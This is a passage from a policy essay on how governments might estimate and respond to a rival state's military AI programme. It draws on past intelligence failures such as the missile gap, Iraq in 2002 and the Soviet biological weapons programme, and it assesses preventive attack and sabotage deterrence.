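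The calculation also covers only one kind of attack. If the rival might independently develop three capabilities, each with a 6% chance of leading to an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 17%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the same leaders would decide on all three. But nobody can be sure they have listed every way a rival could use AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the possible outcomes of frontier AI are unknown. It proposes that analysts first invent plausible disasters systematically and then assign losses and probabilities to them.

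There is a similar dispute over estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that past events provide no evidence about the steps that matter most, and that there is no theory to estimate from instead. An article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that analysts can split such an event into steps that do have precedents, then multiply their chances. Somewhat better evidence is available for judging the threat from a rival state. Tests of AI models and many cases of armed forces adopting new technology provide some evidence for the first two steps. States have also attacked one another often enough to study, though never with a weapon like this one. Multiplying the chances helps analysts find out which judgement matters most, but they should not treat the resulting 6% as a measurement.

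It also helps to know whether an estimate is low because there is evidence against the outcome or because there is little evidence either way. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that experts state separately how much evidence they have for an outcome, how much they have against it, and how much they do not know. In one example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If they do not know about the rest, and their evidence is independent, their combined confidence rises to 32%, since each has some reason for worry and neither has a reason against it. If they instead have evidence against a catastrophe and assign the remaining 85% and 80% to it not happening, one common method of combining their judgements gives 4%.

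An official who hears that two agencies put the chance of a hostile attack at 15% and 20% should therefore ask what the other 85% and 80% represent. The agencies may also have read the same intercepted messages. If so, their estimates are not independent and neither calculation applies. Lohn offers a different method for this case, but concedes that the choice of method can greatly change the answer and sometimes leads to paradoxes.

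### How likely an attack must be before a state should act

Whether 6% is a high or a low chance depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real. If the state acts and there was no threat, it pays *F*, the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing and the threat was real, it pays *M*, the cost of a missed threat. To begin with, assume that it pays nothing when it judges correctly. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to

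*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm does 20 units of harm and a missed threat does 100, the threshold for acting is a probability of 20/120, or about 17%. This lies inside the estimated range of 0.6% to 21%, so the estimate does not settle whether to act. An official should act only if they believe the figures at the top of the range.

One option is to use the midpoint, which at 6% is well below the threshold. That is sensible if the analysts think the middle of each range is the best guess, but they may have given a range because they had no best guess. The threshold is also uncertain. If the harm from a missed threat is set at 300 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 6%, almost exactly the midpoint. At 1,000 it is 2%. Officials who agree on the intelligence can therefore still disagree about what to do if one thinks the country would recover from a blackout within weeks and another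 fears that it would lose a war.

The formula also assumes that the state either acts fully or does nothing, and that acting always works. In practice, a response has a cost *c* even when the threat is real, and it may prevent only a share *e* of the damage. It is worthwhile if *peM* is greater than *c*, so the threshold becomes *c*/(*eM*). If *M* is 100, and repairing the most exposed parts of the grid costs 2 and would prevent half the damage, the threshold is 4%, below the midpoint. An attack on the rival's data centres that costs 20 and also prevents half the damage has a threshold of 40%, far above the top of the range. The state can therefore justify the repairs but not the attack using the same uncertain estimate.

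The formula also omits the option of waiting. At *p* = 20%, acting has an expected loss of 16 and doing nothing has one of 20, so the formula favours acting. But suppose conclusive evidence will arrive in six months and only one in ten real attacks would come before then. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 100, or 2, which is much lower than either. However, evidence is rarely conclusive, and there is little reason to wait if warning time has already run out. For AI in general, the Federation of American Scientists warns that governments that act too early may commit themselves to weak or misdirected measures, while those that wait too long may face risks that are hard to reverse.

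The most serious omission is the rival's reaction. The formula treats *p* as independent of what other states do, like the chance of an earthquake, but a government may change its aims in response to their actions. Suppose that sabotage cuts the chance that the rival builds the model from 40% to 30%, but also convinces its leaders that war is coming, raising the chance that they order an attack from 30% to 50%. If the chance of military use stays at 50%, the overall chance of an attack rises from 6% to 7.5%, even though the sabotage worked as planned.

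### Assuming the worst

If the estimate cannot settle the decision, a cautious government may be tempted to use the top of the range, and it has good reasons to do so. A state that expects a missed threat to end its independence cannot treat that mistake as one more error to average out. A hostile rival will try to look harmless, so the evidence analysts see may be too reassuring. Officials also tend to avoid thinking about events that would upset their plans. Chorev and Predd (2025) observe in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the attacks of September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take.

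Their argument is about preparing for where AI might lead, and a government can do that without believing the worst about a particular rival. Officials can plan for the 21% case while still reporting that the middle estimate is 6%. Keeping the plan separate from the estimate takes some discipline, because people who have spent a year planning for an attack may come to expect one.

If a government's rule for deciding when to act is to assume the worst, any suspicion could justify action, because anyone can imagine a missed threat so disastrous that the threshold for acting falls almost to zero. The rule also doesn't establish which outcome is the worst. A surprise attack by the rival would be terrible, but so would a war that began because the government struck a rival that had planned nothing.

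The rule is most dangerous when both sides follow it. Suppose each government has a threshold of 17% and Washington uses the figures above for China. Beijing believes the United States is further ahead, so it puts the chance that the Americans build such a model at 50–90%, and the chance that their armed forces can use it at 50–90% as well. Beijing is as unsure of American intentions as Washington is of Chinese ones, and puts the chance that American leaders would order an attack at 10–50%.

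| | Washington's estimate of an attack by China | Beijing's estimate of an attack by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Low ends | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Midpoints | 6% | 15% |
| High ends | 21% | 41% |
| Midpoints, but with a 50% chance that the other side's leaders order an attack | 10% | 25% |

If both governments use their midpoints, neither acts, but if both assume the worst, both act, although nothing about either programme has changed. The last row shows how a security dilemma could arise if only Washington assumes the worst. Analysts in Beijing see it prepare for a conflict and raise their estimate of the chance that American leaders would order an attack from 30% to 50%. Their middle estimate is now above the threshold, so Beijing acts without having assumed the worst about anything else. Washington would probably regard this as proof that it had been right.

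How far an arms race driven by worst-case assumptions escalates depends on the offence-defence balance. If each state assumes that its rival has 50% more than it can see, and builds enough to match that, a visible force of 100 leads the other side to build 150, and the first side then builds 225. But if defence is effective enough that a state can offset an assumed 150 with only 90, its rival then needs just 81, and the race dies down even though both still assume the worst. A government that does not know whether AI favours attack or defence cannot tell whether the race it is starting will escalate or die down.

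## How past assessments of hidden weapons programmes went wrong

Archives, inspectors and defectors have since shown how accurate some past threat assessments were. American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force around 1960 and Iraq's weapons in 2002. They underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme for much of the time in between. Soviet intelligence made a different mistake in the early 1980s, when it looked for signs of a nuclear attack that no Western government was planning.

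### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev boasted in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares the main forecast that US intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

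| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

US intelligence agencies' forecast of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have deployed by mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The agencies had followed the Soviet tests closely but had almost no evidence of deployment, so they estimated it from what Soviet factories could produce. They assumed that one plant was making the missile for the low end of their range, and two plants for the high end.

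US analysts also assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6, the missile it was testing, in large numbers. The SS-6 was a reliable rocket but a poor weapon, because it needed enormous support facilities and could not stay fuelled for long. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The SS-6 also launched spacecraft, so continued testing did not show that they wanted many of them as weapons.

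There were signs at the time that the Soviet Union was not building a large missile force. A panel of outside experts had expected it to carry out 30 to 40 missile tests by August 1959. It had carried out only 25, and the panel concluded that this was not a crash programme. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch areas and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers. He found it hard to explain how so many people could have left no trace.

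The Air Force replied that the evidence existed but the search was missing it. The objection had some basis, because American spy planes had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, and the flights stopped when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* describes the difficulty as "proving a negative", since only coverage of every possible site could show that there was no large force.

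Satellites began to provide that coverage in August 1960. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the declassified text of that estimate, forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. The actual figure was 91, within the forecast range even though the agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely deployment areas when they made the forecast.

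Each service's estimate suited its own budget. Three months before the September revision, the Air Force, which stood to gain from a large Soviet missile force, had put that force at 120 launchers or more. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, had put it at "a few". The Army and Navy were right, but a low estimate also suited their budgets, so this is weak evidence that they had reasoned better.

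Even in September, the head of Air Force intelligence thought the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers. One of his four reasons, printed in the State Department's fuller copy of the estimate, was that the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy" indicated a large force. He was inferring capability from intent, while others reasoned in the opposite direction. In fact, Khrushchev was boasting to make up for missiles he did not have.

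Politics also made a better method look dishonest. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now looked at what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. It was sensible to ask what the Soviet Union would choose to build, but the change also helped an administration under attack over defence.

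The agencies were much more accurate about the missiles that threatened Europe. In September 1961 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, about the same as in June, and satellite pictures supported that estimate. A West German official who heard only that the missile gap was a myth would have misjudged the threat to his own country.

The agencies may later have overcorrected. The CIA (1964) expected the Soviet Union to have "some hundreds" of ICBM launchers by the end of the decade and doubted that it would try to match American numbers. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,527 launchers, according to a later estimate published by The Black Vault. That figure is for a date almost three years after the end of the forecast period, and Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, so the forecast may have been reasonable for the government it described.

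### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, American agencies reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade. They also reported that it had biological weapons, mobile laboratories to make them, and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the March 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no biological stockpile, no mobile weapons laboratories and no substantial stock of chemical weapons. It concluded that Iraq had not tried to revive its nuclear weapons programme after 1991.

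President Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, to find out what had gone wrong. Its 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq accepts that analysts had good reason to suspect Saddam Hussein. He had used chemical weapons and obstructed inspectors, and only a handful of his advisers knew about some of his decisions to end the programmes. But the commission criticised analysts for letting their suspicion harden until they in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons.

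In November 1990, US intelligence agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. Throughout the next decade, analysts worried about being fooled again, and some treated evidence against a hidden programme as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding it.

The main new evidence for an Iraqi nuclear programme was a shipment of high-strength aluminium tubes in 2001. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were for artillery rockets. The tubes were the same size and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. This match was the best evidence available at the time of what the tubes were for, but the CIA dismissed the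 rockets as a probable "cover story". Nothing Iraq said about the tubes could then have helped its case, because the CIA was treating the innocent explanation as evidence of guilt.

The tubes' specifications seemed far more precise than a rocket needed, which made the centrifuge theory more plausible. The Iraq Survey Group later found that engineers afraid of a demanding boss had tightened the specifications in the hope of making Iraq's inaccurate rockets more accurate. Officials do many things for reasons that a foreign analyst would never think of, so a strange purchase may have more to do with pressures inside an office than with a weapons programme.

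The Department of Energy still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, citing other purchases and the reassignment of scientists. An official reading the summary would have seen only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissenting. But the agencies that shared the conclusion disagreed about the evidence that most of them considered decisive.

Nearly all the reporting on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Doubts about him never reached the secretary of state, Colin Powell, who described the laboratories to the United Nations. The commission also found that frequent short reports to the president gave an impression of mounting evidence even when they all came from the same source.

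Whether political pressure distorted the estimate is disputed. The WMD Commission found no evidence that it had, and analysts told the commission nobody had made them change a judgement. But according to The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*, Silberman said the commission had no authority to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the change between earlier assessments and the October estimate suggested, but did not prove, that policymakers had influenced the agencies.

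The timing supports the commission on the nuclear question, because the CIA had formed its view of the tubes before the attacks of September 2001 made war with Iraq likely. However, analysts may adjust to what their superiors expect without being ordered to or noticing it, so their testimony could not have ruled this out.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, spread among the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. Its reserve factories could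 have started making thousands of tonnes of agents within a year.

Biopreparat hid its purpose even from many of its own staff. Its institutes had two layers of cover story, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). The public was told that they did civilian research, which made up about 15% of their work. Staff with some clearance were told that the secret work was for defence against biological attack. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 employees, only 30 had clearance to know that it was developing weapons. Many others probably guessed, and one senior scientist thought that everyone there must have understood.

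American analysts suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but could not establish how large it was. *Under the Microscope*, a study of declassified American documents, finds that they underestimated it mainly because biological research is dual-use. A laboratory needs similar equipment to develop a vaccine and a weapon. Other reasons the study gives are that agencies treated the subject as a low priority and tended to assume that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, which may have made it easier to believe that the Soviet Union would too.

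In April 1979, anthrax killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to the National Security Archive, American agencies re-examined their satellite images and intercepted signals only after newspapers had reported an accident at a military site. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* of the outbreak correctly rejected all other causes it considered, including a failed vaccine test. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

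A single accident could not reveal that the Soviet biological weapons programme included dozens of institutes. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of them, revealed this when he defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992. Both knew far more than any satellite could show, but some of what defectors reportedly said was wrong. Leitenberg found no evidence for a widely repeated claim, associated with Alibek, that the Soviet Union had put biological warheads on ICBMs.

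American and British officials confronted the Soviet leadership about its biological weapons programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew of the programme while he was denying it. Documents published by Hoffman (2010) show that the top leadership debated the cover-up. Military officials also lied to Gorbachev about the programme. When Alibek brought the foreign ministry a draft reply to one protest, the deputy minister told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Foreign governments judging Soviet intentions therefore could not rely on statements from Soviet diplomats or even the president, whether sincere or not.

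The United States had also given Moscow false information. The FBI and the Army used a double agent to suggest, even after 1969, that America was secretly continuing its biological programme. They stopped in 1971, once other agencies found out. It is unclear from the Soviet leadership's papers whether this deception affected its decision. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it did not, but he still considers the deception extraordinarily foolish. The FBI and the Army had hoped to mislead Soviet scientists, but they risked persuading Soviet leaders that the United States would cheat on the treaty.

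### RYAN and Able Archer

In 1981 the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, began a programme to detect Western preparations for a surprise first strike. It was called RYAN, an abbreviation of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, an article for the CIA's journal, Fischer mentions a 1981 KGB estimate of the Soviet Union's position that was very different from the estimates of the 1970s. Soviet leaders also remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, which Stalin had refused to expect.

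KGB officers abroad received lists of signs of a possible attack. In London these included lights burning late in government buildings, unusual numbers of cars outside them, and a rise in the price paid for donated blood, although British blood donors are not paid. Most of the other signs could easily have peaceful explanations, such as a budget deadline. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as further grounds for concern.

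In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Relations were already very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise Soviet commanders raised the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland.

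How close this came to war is still disputed. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war and were partly trying to frighten Western voters. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had access to secret files, concluded instead that some Soviet leaders' fear had been real and that the United States might unknowingly have put relations on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles disputed this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing that Soviet and East European records do not show leaders preparing to strike in response to the exercise.

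The evidence that the Soviets generally feared an attack is stronger than the evidence that war nearly broke out in November. Soviet commanders raised the alert level of some aircraft, which could reflect fear of an attack or the caution that any large exercise might prompt. Until the Soviet General Staff's records are open, historians cannot be sure how its leaders interpreted the exercise.

Whatever happened that month, the suspicion behind RYAN was wrong, because NATO was not preparing a first strike. The Soviet side had a better source than lit windows. Rainer Rupp, who spied for East Germany at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported no preparations for an attack.

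*Watching the Bear*, the CIA's retrospective on its analysis of the Soviet Union, describes a blind spot among American analysts, who tended to see Soviet aims as mainly or entirely offensive. As a result, they gave too little attention to how the Soviet Union might react to American forces, including forces that the United States had built in response to their estimates.

### The same faults in an assessment of AI

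The analysts who predicted a missile gap based their forecasts on what Soviet factories could make. An AI analyst would repeat the mistake by calculating the largest model that China's chips could train and reporting that China probably has one. Chinese companies may instead be waiting for better hardware before they attempt a very large run, much as the Soviet Union waited for a better missile. To expose the error, the analyst should list what such a model would require besides chips, such as months of uninterrupted power at a large site and a team of engineers, and look for those things. The analyst should also keep old forecasts based on capacity and compare them with what the rival released.

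Analysts can treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. If nobody can find a secret Chinese military AI model, someone will suggest that the PLA must be hiding it well. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely the search was to find the model if it existed. Suppose satellites have photographed half the places where a rival could put a launch site and found none. If the rival has one site, there is a 50% chance that the pictures missed it. If it has ten, placed independently, the chance that the pictures missed them all is 0.5 to the power of 10, or about 0.1%. An analyst who started with even odds between ten sites and none should now think ten very unlikely, but one who started with even odds between one site and none should still put the chance of one at 33%.

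A rival that knows which areas the satellites cover would put all ten sites elsewhere, so the true chance of missing them is higher than 0.1%. But the calculation shows why Inlow was right to worry about his missing construction workers. For AI, a search that finds nothing is fairly good evidence against a hidden national network of giant data centres, but almost no evidence against a small military team adapting an open-weight model on a few hundred chips. Analysts can judge how much an empty search means by writing down, before they start, what they should find if the programme exists and how likely they are to find it.

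Analysts also need to avoid overreacting to their last mistake. The surprise of 1991 helped produce the error of 2002, and the missile gap may have contributed to the low forecast of 1964. After DeepSeek's success surprised Washington in January 2025, American analysts had a similar reason not to underestimate China again. They could guard against overcorrecting by asking what they would conclude from the same evidence if their last mistake had been to overestimate China.

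The mistake in RYAN was to count signs that fit any intent. Analysts watching for hostile use of AI might count new data centres, military contracts with AI companies, engineers recruited by the armed forces and research that companies have stopped publishing. A state preparing for war might do all of these things, but so might one with a growing AI industry. Software could make the problem worse by monitoring thousands of such signs at once. Suppose an intelligence service tracks 300 indicators, and each appears by chance in 5% of ordinary weeks. About 15 will appear in an average quiet week, so a weekly report that only listed them would always look alarming. Anything from 8 to 22 would be normal, even if the indicators were unrelated.

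Keeping records of quiet weeks would expose this. A simpler check is to apply the list of hostile indicators to one's own country. American AI companies also build huge data centres, sell to the armed forces and publish less than they used to. If the United States scores as highly as China on an American list, the list is measuring how much AI a country has. Analysts in Beijing could test their own list the same way.

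Estimates of a rival's AI programme would probably face policy pressure from more directions than missile estimates did. Armed forces can use a rival's progress to argue for larger budgets, and AI companies can use it to argue for subsidies or lighter regulation. Chip makers that want to sell to the rival have reasons to play down the danger. Groups with such interests can still be right, as the Army and Navy were in their missile estimates. An agency can check for policy pressure by recording which new evidence caused each change in an estimate. If an estimate rises sharply after a change in government policy and the record contains no new evidence, someone outside the agency should review it.

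A false story like Curveball's could also spread more easily about an AI programme. A single anonymous claim about a secret model could appear in ten news reports and several official summaries, each citing another. The analyst has to trace every report to its origin, count the separate origins, and find out whether the original source could have known what he claimed. These checks might not have exposed Curveball as a liar, but they would have shown how little else supported his story.

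These checks work better together because each can mislead on its own. An analyst who accepted only positive evidence would have been right about Iraq in 2002 but wrong about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1985. One who assumed that a secretive state was cheating would have been right about the Soviet Union but wrong about Iraq. Analysts using either rule still need to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the programme existed and how likely it would be if it did not.

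### Where the comparison with AI fails

Belief in the missile gap ended once satellites had photographed the likely launch areas and analysts could count the launchers. Even the Air Force would then have found it hard to defend an estimate in the hundreds. Analysts cannot use photographs to count AI models in this way.

The Soviet biological programme is a closer comparison to AI, since it also hid military work among civilian institutions. But the Biological Weapons Convention had banned Biopreparat's weapons work, so one proven weapons laboratory was strong evidence of bad faith. No treaty generally bans military AI. Proof that a Chinese company was adapting a model for the PLA would not by itself be comparable evidence, because the United States openly does the same kind of work.

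Foreign governments could not test Khrushchev's missiles, but anyone can test the models that Chinese companies publish. A bluff like his is therefore harder to sustain about released models, though not about secret ones. A defector from an AI laboratory might also be less useful than Pasechnik was, because he knew what his institute had made, while AI developers may not know everything their models can do.

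The missile gap took four years to resolve, and more than seventeen years passed between the biological weapons convention and Pasechnik's defection. By the time archives or defectors revealed what a 2026 AI model could do, its owner would have replaced it several times. Analysts will therefore get fewer useful corrections from such disclosures and will have to test their estimates against new releases within months.

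### The estimates that nobody studies

These cases are well known because the assessments went badly wrong. Bush appointed the Robb-Silberman commission because American forces could not find the Iraqi weapons, and he probably would not have done so if they had found them. Correct estimates attract much less attention. Few people remember that the Iraq estimate was right about some of the country's missiles exceeding the permitted range.

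Studying only failures makes it easy to blame a method that appears in many of them. Suppose an agency makes 100 estimates of hidden programmes and gets 80 right. Historians examine 15 of the 20 failures and find that analysts relied on factory capacity in 12 of them, or 80%. If analysts also relied on it in 64 of the 80 correct estimates, the share is the same, and the method did not make failure more likely. Nobody has the figures to make this comparison for real estimates, so the faults described here are plausible rather than proven causes of error.

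The Arms Control Association reports that the commission thought American intelligence on other weapons programmes, such as those of North Korea and Iran, was not much better than on Iraq. This suggests that the problems were not limited to Iraq, although an agency with poor information can still reach a correct judgement, especially if it admits how little it knows.

The sample probably also contains too few underestimates. A state that overestimates a rival's programme and then invades will discover the mistake when it searches the country, but a state that underestimates a hidden programme may never find out if the rival never uses it. Without Pasechnik and the defectors who followed him, the Soviet biological programme might still be an unproven American suspicion. As late as 2014, Leitenberg wrote that the Russian defence ministry's three main laboratories remained closed to outsiders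 and that nobody could tell whether their work on biological weapons had ended.

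## Choosing a response when the assessment stays uncertain

A government may check its assessment against every past error and still not know what a rival's AI can do or what the rival wants. It has to respond anyway, even if only by waiting. It can attack the rival's programme, threaten to sabotage it, make its own country less vulnerable, reassure the rival, or exchange information with it. These responses differ greatly in how much knowledge of the rival they require and how much harm they do if the government has misjudged the rival.

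| Response | What the government has to know | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive attack | How dangerous the rival will become, what its leaders would do, and whether an attack would work | It starts an unnecessary war, or holds back and loses its chance |
| Deterrence by sabotage | When the rival is close to a dangerous capability | It damages a harmless project or misses a dangerous one |
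| Resilience | Which kinds of attack are plausible, from anyone | It pays for protection it did not need |
| Restraint | Whether the rival would be reassured or would take advantage | It gives up an advantage to a hostile state |
| Exchange of information | Roughly how close the two programmes are | It gives away secrets or speeds up the race |

### Preventive attack

A preventive attack on a rival's AI programme makes sense only if several judgements are all correct. The programme must be about to shift the balance of power substantially, and the rival's leaders must be likely to exploit the shift. The attack must also stop or seriously delay the work, with consequences the attacker can bear, and it must be true that milder measures would fail.

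In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applied it to AGI in three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but thought a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers preventive military action more generally, including attacks that fall short of war.

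A state may be more willing to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's, even though it has more to fear from a rival's monopoly than from the end of its own. To prevent a rival's monopoly, it would have to attack the country that was ahead while AGI was still a forecast. A state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked, and might expect it to make an attack easier.

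The history of nuclear weapons gives this some support. Israel, which almost certainly has the only nuclear weapons in the Middle East, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 before it attacked Iran in 2025. Governments have been more cautious with stronger opponents. When the United States had a nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, it did not attack the Soviet Union. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, but no attack took place, and China carried out its first test in 1964. A country that monopolised AGI might therefore be a greater danger to weak states than to nuclear powers.

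Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as its capabilities. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) describes a trap for people who advise governments. If they persuade leaders that AI will transform the world, they may make an attack more likely, but if they say little, they leave leaders unprepared. The same beliefs can also encourage a race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that an American race to superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If it would, China has a strong reason to stop the United States from building it.

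Poor intelligence can cause a preventive war even when the state attacked was not building up its military power. *Known Unknowns* (Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, 2014) models one state deciding whether to begin such a build-up and another deciding whether to attack to prevent it. If the second state can see the build-up, its threat to attack deters the first state and there is peace. If the build-up can stay hidden, the first state is tempted to finish it in secret and present its rival with the result. The second state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

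Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival has a secret programme, and that spies would discover 60% of such programmes in time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.7), or 15%, and a government that attacks only when the chance is at least 20% would not attack. But if the spies would discover only 20% of programmes, the chance falls only to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.7), or 26%, and the same government would attack despite a 74% chance that there is no programme.

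Better weapons can make such mistakes more common. If cheaper or more effective weapons lower the threshold from 20% to 10%, the government attacks even when it has the better spies, and in 85% of such cases the rival has no programme. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion for a rival that adjusts its behaviour to the risk of attack. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

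AI research is easy to hide, so it fits the dangerous version of the model. However, the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which raises the threshold for a large attack far above 20%. The model is more worrying for a country that has a promising AI programme but cannot retaliate.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think states can use the threat of smaller attacks to prevent a monopoly on superintelligence. Any state that tried to gain one would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert operations that spoil training runs and could go as far as destroying data centres. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They think states would behave roughly this way anyway, and want governments to make the arrangement more stable.

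The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power retaliates after an attack it could hardly miss. Under MAIM, however, a state has to act before anything has happened to it, so it must judge how close its rival is to superintelligence.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that states can monitor rival AI programmes well enough for deterrence to work. First, chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm might matter just as much. Second, a laboratory could make a breakthrough before foreign analysts understand what they are seeing. Third, there are many laboratories to watch, at least a dozen of them in the United States, and each may have several sites. Fourth, spies sent to monitor a laboratory could also steal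 its methods, so monitoring may speed up the race it is meant to restrain.

Arnold describes how a mistake might happen. China buys a large stock of advanced chips for a national cloud service, American officials conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, and they order sabotage. If each side had a 5% chance a year of making such a mistake, the chance of at least one over ten years would be 64%.

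Replying to their critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the view that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them (quoted in Patell and Guest). If they are right, a state that refuses to act on uncertain evidence also takes an enormous risk.

A common objection to the proposal is that no clear line separates a dangerous AI project from an ordinary one, so nobody would know when to act. Delaney answers in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a vague threat can still deter. NATO countries have not said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before they shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. A state could also show its limits by starting with a small cyberattack and leaving time to negotiate.

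These are good answers about how to deter a rival, but they are less help to the government making the threat, which still has to decide whether to act on it with the evidence available at the time. Starting small at least reduces the harm from a mistake, since spoiling the training run of a harmless model might delay a company by only a few weeks.

Delaney also estimates how likely MAIM is to work, assuming that the United States is ahead. He sees a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works. Lowering all three figures by 15 percentage points gives 11%,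 and raising them by 15 gives 48%. Delaney treats the three judgements as largely independent, but he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is more critical. It argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The threat of attack may also encourage a state to race faster, since whoever reaches superintelligence first could block the other's attack. And because nobody could tell when the critical moment had come, each side would watch the other with an intensity close to paranoia. Mazarr repeats the main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

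The number of sites is the weakest of these objections for now, because few data centres can train a frontier model, and Delaney thinks computing power is centralised enough to sabotage fairly easily. The objection about knowing when to act is harder to answer.

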